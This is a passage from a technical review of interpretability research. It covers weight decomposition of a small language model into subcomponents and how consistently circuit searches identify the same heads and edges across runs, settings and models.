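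On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the columns to within 1% of their true lengths. It also handled a three-layer version of the 100-function task, while APD had struggled with more than two layers. In the one-layer version, the methods gave different results for one matrix, the MLP's second. APD had split it into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that always act together as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poor choice of k caused the APD result. Pieces that look like sensible mechanisms can therefore result from the settings.

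### Searching for the worst ablation

Random ablations test typical combinations of subcomponents and can miss the most damaging ones. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training on random ablations alone, removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents did much more harm than removing a random combination. Their adversarial method, VPD, also uses an optimiser to find the most harmful masks that g allows, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

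They use an extreme case to explain why the test must be so strict. A decomposition could invent a separate component for each training text, built to give the right output only on that text. Used one at a time, these components would reproduce the model perfectly, but we would learn nothing from them about how it works. They fail the test once the supposedly unimportant components can be added back at any strength, because the components interfere with one another.

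VPD also corrects a weakness in the rank-one limit. Two unrelated mechanisms can fit into one rank-one matrix, for example if one operates when x · r is strongly positive and the other when it is strongly negative. Counting the subcomponents in use gives training no reason to separate them. VPD therefore adds a cost of s · log2(1 + s) for a subcomponent that the model needs at s token positions:

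```
one subcomponent needed at 8 positions        8 × log2(9)      =  25.4
two subcomponents needed at 4 positions each  2 × 4 × log2(5)  =  18.6
```

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and six attention heads of width 128 in each layer. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position.

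The number of subcomponents in use does not seem to depend on how many the researchers supply. In runs with half, the same, twice and four times as many, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens.

Running the model on its subcomponents shows how much of its behaviour they capture. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

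| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents marked as important reproduce much of what the model does, but they perform only about as well as a model 12% of the way through training, so some of the computation is missing.

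In the attention part of layer 1 (the second layer), VPD left 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents in use, a total of 386 candidate directions in matrices that hold 2,359,296 weights. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one value subcomponent responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another responds mostly to words about time, such as "December" and "2002".

None of the query or key subcomponents lies wholly in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the computation is spread across heads. No part of VPD's training rewards a subcomponent for having exactly zero weight in a head, so small nonzero weights would be unsurprising. The share of a direction that falls in each head also depends on the scaling of that head's queries and keys, which is arbitrary. Stronger evidence has to come from what the subcomponents do in each head.

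### Splitting the match score into pairs

The output-side vector w of a query or key subcomponent has 768 numbers, 128 for each head. If w^h is the slice for head h, the head's match score between positions i and j splits into one term for each pair of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

```
match score in head h  =  sum over pairs of  (x_i · r_q) · (w_q^h · R · w_k^h^T) · (x_j · r_k)
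```

R is the rotation that rotary embeddings apply for the distance between the two tokens. The first factor measures how strongly the attending token activates q, and the last measures how strongly the other token activates k. Only the middle factor differs across the six heads. With 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, each head's score has 720 such terms.

Here is an illustration with x_i · r_q = 2 and x_j · r_k = 3:

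```
              middle factor               contribution to score
              1 token back   10 back      1 token back   10 back
head A            0.5          0.0            3.0          0.0
head B            0.3         -0.1            1.8         -0.6
```

This pair makes both heads attend to the previous token. A singular value decomposition would have to describe the effect separately for each head and would not show that the same weight directions produce it in both.

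### Attention to recent tokens

L1H1 and several other heads in layer 1 attend to the previous token. L1H1 looks like the obvious place to study this behaviour because it gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, more than any other head in the layer.

The largest query subcomponent in the layer, Q316, and the largest key subcomponent, K329, are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Both have their greatest weight in L1H1 but also substantial weight in other heads. Their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, both in L1H1 and in other heads.

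Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the query subcomponents one at a time. Only removing Q316 had a clear effect, and it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Subtracting the Q316–K329 term from the match scores also removed this attention. A probe confined to L1H1 would therefore find only part of the weights that make layer 1 attend to recent tokens.

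This does not establish that the heads share a single mechanism. Suppose two heads attend to the previous token independently, but their queries read the same direction r from the residual stream. Their weights then add up to one rank-one matrix:

```
r^T · w_1  +  r^T · w_2  =  r^T · (w_1 + w_2)
```

VPD favors decompositions with fewer pieces, so it would tend to return one subcomponent here even if neither head relied on the other. This is a real possibility for Q316, which is important almost everywhere and may read something common to nearly all tokens. The ablation measured attention, not the model's predictions. Measuring predictions after removing only Q316's L1H1 slice, and again after removing only its other slices, would show how much each head matters.

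The other heads may also carry information that L1H1 does not. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to. Compared with random matrices, the heads' reading directions overlapped about as much or slightly less, and their writing directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. This hints that each head copies different information from recent tokens. If so, leaving out the other heads would lose some of that information, but the differences from random matrices were very small.

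### Attention to punctuation, and to "it" and "there"

Q316 also pairs with K119, a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and to some common words such as "the". K119 is important at 16% of positions. The pair directs attention to the boundaries between parts of a text. L1H4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, L1H0 and L1H5 to ones a few tokens back, and L1H2 only weakly to very recent ones. The model could use this information to close a bracket or continue a list.

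The evidence for this behaviour comes from the pair's middle factors and its contribution to attention on example texts. There is no ablation like the one for Q316. If the account is right, Q316 would be a poor target for changing how the model handles boundaries, because the change would also disturb attention to recent tokens. Changing K119 should interfere less.

Query subcomponent Q308 is a partial exception to the spread across heads, with most of its weight in L1H3, some in L1H5 and very little elsewhere. It responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with K218, which responds to "it", and K485, which responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", though not very precisely, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A search limited to L1H3 would capture most of this mechanism, so whether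 one head is enough depends on the behaviour.

Q308 can also be strongly active without being important. It responds to "was" in both "he was" and "it was", but it usually becomes important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because without a matching key its query has little effect on where the heads attend. A researcher who looked only at its activations would mistake it for a general detector of linking verbs.

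### How many subcomponents does one prediction need?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. When they removed everything outside the set, six subcomponents were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry information from "princess" to "lost" through the attention part of layer 3. The other two respond to the verb and raise the scores of pronouns.

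The six subcomponents are an incomplete explanation because they can produce "her" but can't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. An optimiser that could restore any of the omitted subcomponents, fully or partly, pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005. When the search had to find a set that withstood such interference, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

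Bushnaq and colleagues think most methods that find circuits by learning a mask have the same problem. If so, a masking search may return a short list of weight directions that is sufficient for a behaviour but omits most of the directions that affect it.

### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear role, a researcher should be able to change that role by editing a single weight direction. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)". They found several subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these, they kept the input-side vector r and replaced the output-side vector w to strongly raise the score of "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

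They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank change, which they applied to the same matrix. For each method, they weighed how probable "o" became against how much other predictions changed. LoRA trained on ten examples did better than the hand edit on text near the emoticons, but worse on the rest of the dataset. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both.

The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, and its limited side effects support the claim that r responds mainly to emoticons. But the researchers call the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to this task. The edit also involved an MLP, so it does not show whether editing an attention subcomponent such as Q316 would work equally well across several heads.

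### Is the decomposition reliable?

By its own main test, the decomposition is only partly successful. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved when an optimiser ablated subcomponents marked as unimportant:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore destroy the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want a decomposition to resist every such combination, because many inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, and an optimiser can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They don't know how much resistance is enough, but they suspect that a much better decomposition is possible.

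Repeated runs also agree only moderately. The researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run from a different random start. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the input-side vectors, 0.48 for the output-side vectors and 0.28 for the full rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 for full matrices before training. The researchers suggest that several decompositions may be equally valid. Even so, before treating Q316 as a meaningful direction, a researcher should check that another run finds a similar one.

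The model is also very small by current standards, and larger models may spread attention over heads differently. VPD takes a lot of compute even at this size. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model under study.

### Layer boundaries remain

VPD ignores the boundaries between heads but not those between weight matrices. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so it can't span two layers even if the model's computation does. APD's components could span layers, but storing them would take too much memory in a language model. VPD therefore scales better than APD but can't directly test whether layers are natural units.

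Some behaviours involve several layers. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating the relevant attention output subcomponents at "v" reduces this to 0.015 when the ablation is in layer 1 and to 0.02 when it is in layer 2. Layer 2's search for the opening bracket depends partly on what layer 1 has already copied to "v", so the two layers work partly in sequence.

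Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token positions, in order to recover mechanisms that span multiple matrices. One group contains value subcomponents from layers 1 and 2 that respond to opening angle brackets. But this grouping cannot reliably join the parts of a mechanism that act on different tokens. For instance, the query and key subcomponents of an induction head may never be important at the same position. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it in their analyses.

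## Would a second search find the same heads and connections?

Two searches of the same model can return circuits that share very few edges. The two circuits could be different mechanisms or different partial descriptions of the same one. Redundancy in the model is one cause of the disagreement, and it can also hide important heads from a search. Separate runs of parameter decomposition also differ, recovering only moderately similar weight directions.

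### Redundant heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2's IOI circuit, other heads copied the name instead, an example of self-repair. Chen and colleagues describe a related finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that another part of the model compensated after they ablated an important head or layer, and called this the Hydra effect. An ablation therefore measures the damage that remains after the rest of the model has adjusted, which can be much less than the head normally contributes.

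Redundancy can hide a unit even when nothing adjusts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1:

```
                     X = 0    X = 1
nothing changed        0        1
A set to zero          0        1
B set to zero          0        1
both set to zero       0        0
A set to one           1        1
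```

Ablating one unit at a time finds neither A nor B, as with any OR gate. A search for the smallest faithful circuit finds one of them, but the choice is arbitrary because {A} and {B} are equally faithful and equally small. Exchanging A and B leaves the model unchanged, so a general preference for simple circuits can't decide between them.

The researcher can use the last row of the table to choose between the circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves {A, B}. Setting A to 1 is a form of activation patching, because A has the value 1 when X is 1. The test works here because the researcher already knows which units to change. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate redundant routes.

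### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits on purpose. They trained a mask over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, using zero ablation. They then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first:

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| IOI accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
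| IOI accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either circuit. Accuracy here is how often the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. On several grammar tasks and a task of completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits shared between 5.1% and 11.0% of their edges, and every circuit scored at least 91%.

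Chen and colleagues conclude that a behaviour can have several distinct mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. They contrast these mechanisms with backup heads, which mostly start to contribute after an ablation.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If the two circuits were independent routes, like A and B in the example, the second should still do the task after the first is removed. The remaining model contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, or 93%, yet it does no better than guessing. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the training objective may be responsible, because it rewards masks whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. Either way, the experiment doesn't establish that two complete mechanisms run side by side.

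Despite the penalty, the two circuits also share about twice as many edges as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of their sizes. Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty, which produced circuits averaging 929 edges. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits, whereas 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%, so the circuits seem to have a small common core.

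### A route that the model may not normally use

Within this core, Chen and colleagues found a chain of three edges that produced the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the values of L10H7, and then to the final scores.

L10H7 is a surprising head to find in this role. Wang and colleagues had identified it as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name. Zero ablation suggests an explanation. The chain supplies nothing to the head's queries and keys, so its match scores are the same for every token and it attends to all of them equally. If it lowers the score of each name it reads, the name that occurs twice loses about twice as much:

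```
               times in sentence    change in score (illustrative)
Mary                   1                     -2
John                   2                     -4
```

"Mary", the right answer, then has the higher score. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers its score. If this explanation is correct, the three edges do the task by a method that exists only because the researchers zeroed everything else.

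Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these edges. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing one edge at a time would have missed all three. The large drop is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already block it.

When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on IOI. They did find sparse, accurate circuits when they searched separately on each order of the two names, and concluded that no single edge is indispensable. But separating the orders makes the task easier, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can choose it without detecting which name is repeated.

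Searches can disagree even without zero ablation. ACDC visits the heads in a layer in an arbitrary order. Changing that order while replacing removed edges with corrupted values gave circuits that averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. Edge pruning, which learns a mask, also uses values from other prompts. Any two of its IOI circuits shared at least 34% of their edges when the objective was to match all of the model's word probabilities, but some pairs shared as little as 6.4% when the objective was only to choose the right name.

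Many sets of edges can meet the weak requirement of choosing the right name. The number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,491 has more than 1,900 digits. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the edges' contributions are roughly additive, some very different sets must give the same answers. The proof does not show that the model normally uses those sets as separate mechanisms.

### Can faithfulness identify the better circuit?

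If a search returns several circuits, a researcher would normally keep the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this is a good choice. They ran four search methods, with 30 runs each, on four tasks, including IOI, in pretrained language models. They compared circuits of equal size on faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, and on accuracy on new prompts. For most tasks, the correct answer was defined as the intact model's output.

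The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more faithful circuit was the less accurate one. Random choice would give at most 50%.

| Search method | Resampling ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Learned mask | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Under zero ablation, faithfulness was therefore a poor guide. The comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to measure accuracy on the new prompts. The average loss from a mistake was also only one to four percentage points in most cases. Combining a learned mask with zero ablation, the same general approach that Chen and colleagues used, gave the largest average loss, at nearly 12 points.

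Geng and colleagues think that the ablated signals change the circuit's operating conditions, so faithfulness partly measures how well a circuit tolerates unusual inputs. They took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, on both the original and new prompts. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair, so the result shows that a correction usually exists, but not that a researcher would know which signals to restore.

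### Different edges, same computation

In copying experiments by Makou and colleagues, circuits changed with how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. Each prompt draws its words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them, which makes five conditions. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits.

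In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference between bands is real but much smaller than the variation between repeated searches on the same band.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differing edges have different functions. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only for one frequency band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. They call this *phantom specialisation* because the circuits look specialised for rare or common words, but each works almost equally well on both.

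The edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is too strict, because different searches can select different edges from an interchangeable pair.

The researchers got more direct evidence by taking the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and inserting it into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits again differed in structure but worked across conditions.

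To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues repeated the edge test on their small transformers, which use separate components for the copying rule and the memory rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The ratio of the benefit on the other rule to the benefit on the edges' own rule was −0.06, compared with ratios of 0.81 to 0.99 across word frequencies and both language tasks.

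The control was an easy case because copying relied on attention heads and memory relied on MLPs. Two similar mechanisms in a pretrained model could be harder to distinguish. Each circuit also includes an edge at every token position or at none, so the tests could miss a case where two conditions use the same edge at different positions.

### Scoring whole units instead of edges

Researchers can easily miss phantom specialisation if they keep every outgoing edge of each selected unit. In the largest Pythia model, keeping only the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same units raised accuracy to about 97%, because the extra edges restored most of the missing connections.

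The higher figure may be enough for a researcher to choose heads for a weight search, but the search won't be much narrower if the circuit includes most of the model's heads.

### Varying the analyst's choices

A researcher also has to choose a metric, an ablation and a rule for the circuit's size. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices for IOI in GPT-2 small, using options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

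Conclusions about layers varied too. A fixed rule classified 47.9% of the circuits as mainly in early layers, 43.6% as late and 8.5% as middle. Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, because most large circuits were classified as early and most small ones as late. Among circuits of the same size, the classification differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were barely more accurate than guessing at predicting the right name. The disagreement might therefore be smaller among circuits that a researcher would take seriously.

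Mahale disputes that these circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. If they performed the same computation, they should tend to fail on the same prompts. But two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance from their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.015.

Makou and colleagues found agreement of 78–93% in their larger models, but this is weaker evidence of interchangeability than it appears, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Their tests of transfer and swapped activations are stronger evidence. Mahale's circuits also differed in the type of ablation, which can itself cause errors, whereas the main comparison by Makou and colleagues used the same ablation throughout.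 The two results could both be correct if repeating a search under fixed settings returns versions of one mechanism, but changing the settings returns circuits that behave differently.

### Do heads vary as much as edges?

Edges can vary much more than heads between searches. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 354 incoming edges, because each of 118 earlier sources connects separately to its queries, keys and values. Two circuits can both include the head without sharing any of these edges.

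In the copying task, the important heads mostly recurred. Makou and colleagues found that the core shared by all conditions contained every induction head in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and seven of the eight in the 410-million-parameter model. Previous-token heads were also more common in the core than elsewhere. Many of the edges that varied came from heads that attend mainly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

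Two circuits can also agree on heads just because they are large. In Mahale's study, random circuits of 1,000 or more edges included every head and MLP in GPT-2. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found have more than 1,000 edges each, so they could share nearly all their heads while sharing only 4.1% of their edges. To judge whether agreement on heads is meaningful, a researcher needs to compare it with the agreement between random circuits of the same size.

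Sharing heads doesn't establish that two circuits work in the same way either. Makou and colleagues cite earlier research in which the circuits for IOI and for a question about object colours shared about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that one name mover receives different signals when the order of the names changes.

For a weight search, a stable list of heads is enough to decide which heads' weights to examine. Unstable edges mainly make it unclear which of a head's matrices to examine first, since each incoming edge leads to W_Q, W_K or W_V. But lists of heads also vary, as the low recall of task heads in Llama 3.1 8B showed, so it is worth repeating the search even when only the heads matter.

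### Making a search more reliable

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search on new samples of prompts and keep the edges that most runs select. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. In their copying task, combining three runs this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeated searches can take a lot of compute, since finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

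Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of voting into a guarantee. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Include an edge if its estimated chance of selection is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its chance of being left out is reliably above τ. Otherwise, make no decision and omit the edge from the certified circuit.

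With 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude an edge would stay the same after any r changes to the original prompts, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

```
r  =  log(1.5 - τ) / log(p), rounded down

τ = 0.95, p = 0.60     (-0.598) / (-0.511)    =   1.17     r = 1
τ = 0.95, p = 0.99     (-0.598) / (-0.01005)  =  59.5      r = 59
```

A larger r requires deleting more of the prompts in each run, so it needs a larger dataset. Reusing stored calculations keeps the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

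Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. On three tasks (IOI, a harder version of IOI, and completing a range of years), the certified circuits matched the ordinary circuits' 100% accuracy with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. On new kinds of prompt for the harder version of IOI, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not to the ablation, metric or search algorithm. In Mahale's study, changing the sampled prompts had almost no effect on the conclusions, while the choice of metric had the largest effect. A certified circuit can also be stable without being unique. In the example with units A and B, an algorithm that always chose A would produce a certificate for A and never find B. If it chose each half the time, the certified circuit would contain neither. The undecided edges are therefore worth keeping as a list of possible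 alternatives.

Another check is to run the same search on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with activation probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The same comparison would show whether a circuit's score depends on what the model learned or could arise from the search alone.

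None of these checks shows whether two different circuits perform different computations. To test this, a researcher can run each circuit on the other's prompts, as Makou and colleagues did across word frequencies. If both circuits still work, their different edges are not evidence of two mechanisms. If one fails, the researcher can swap activations between the two kinds of prompt to find where the computations differ.
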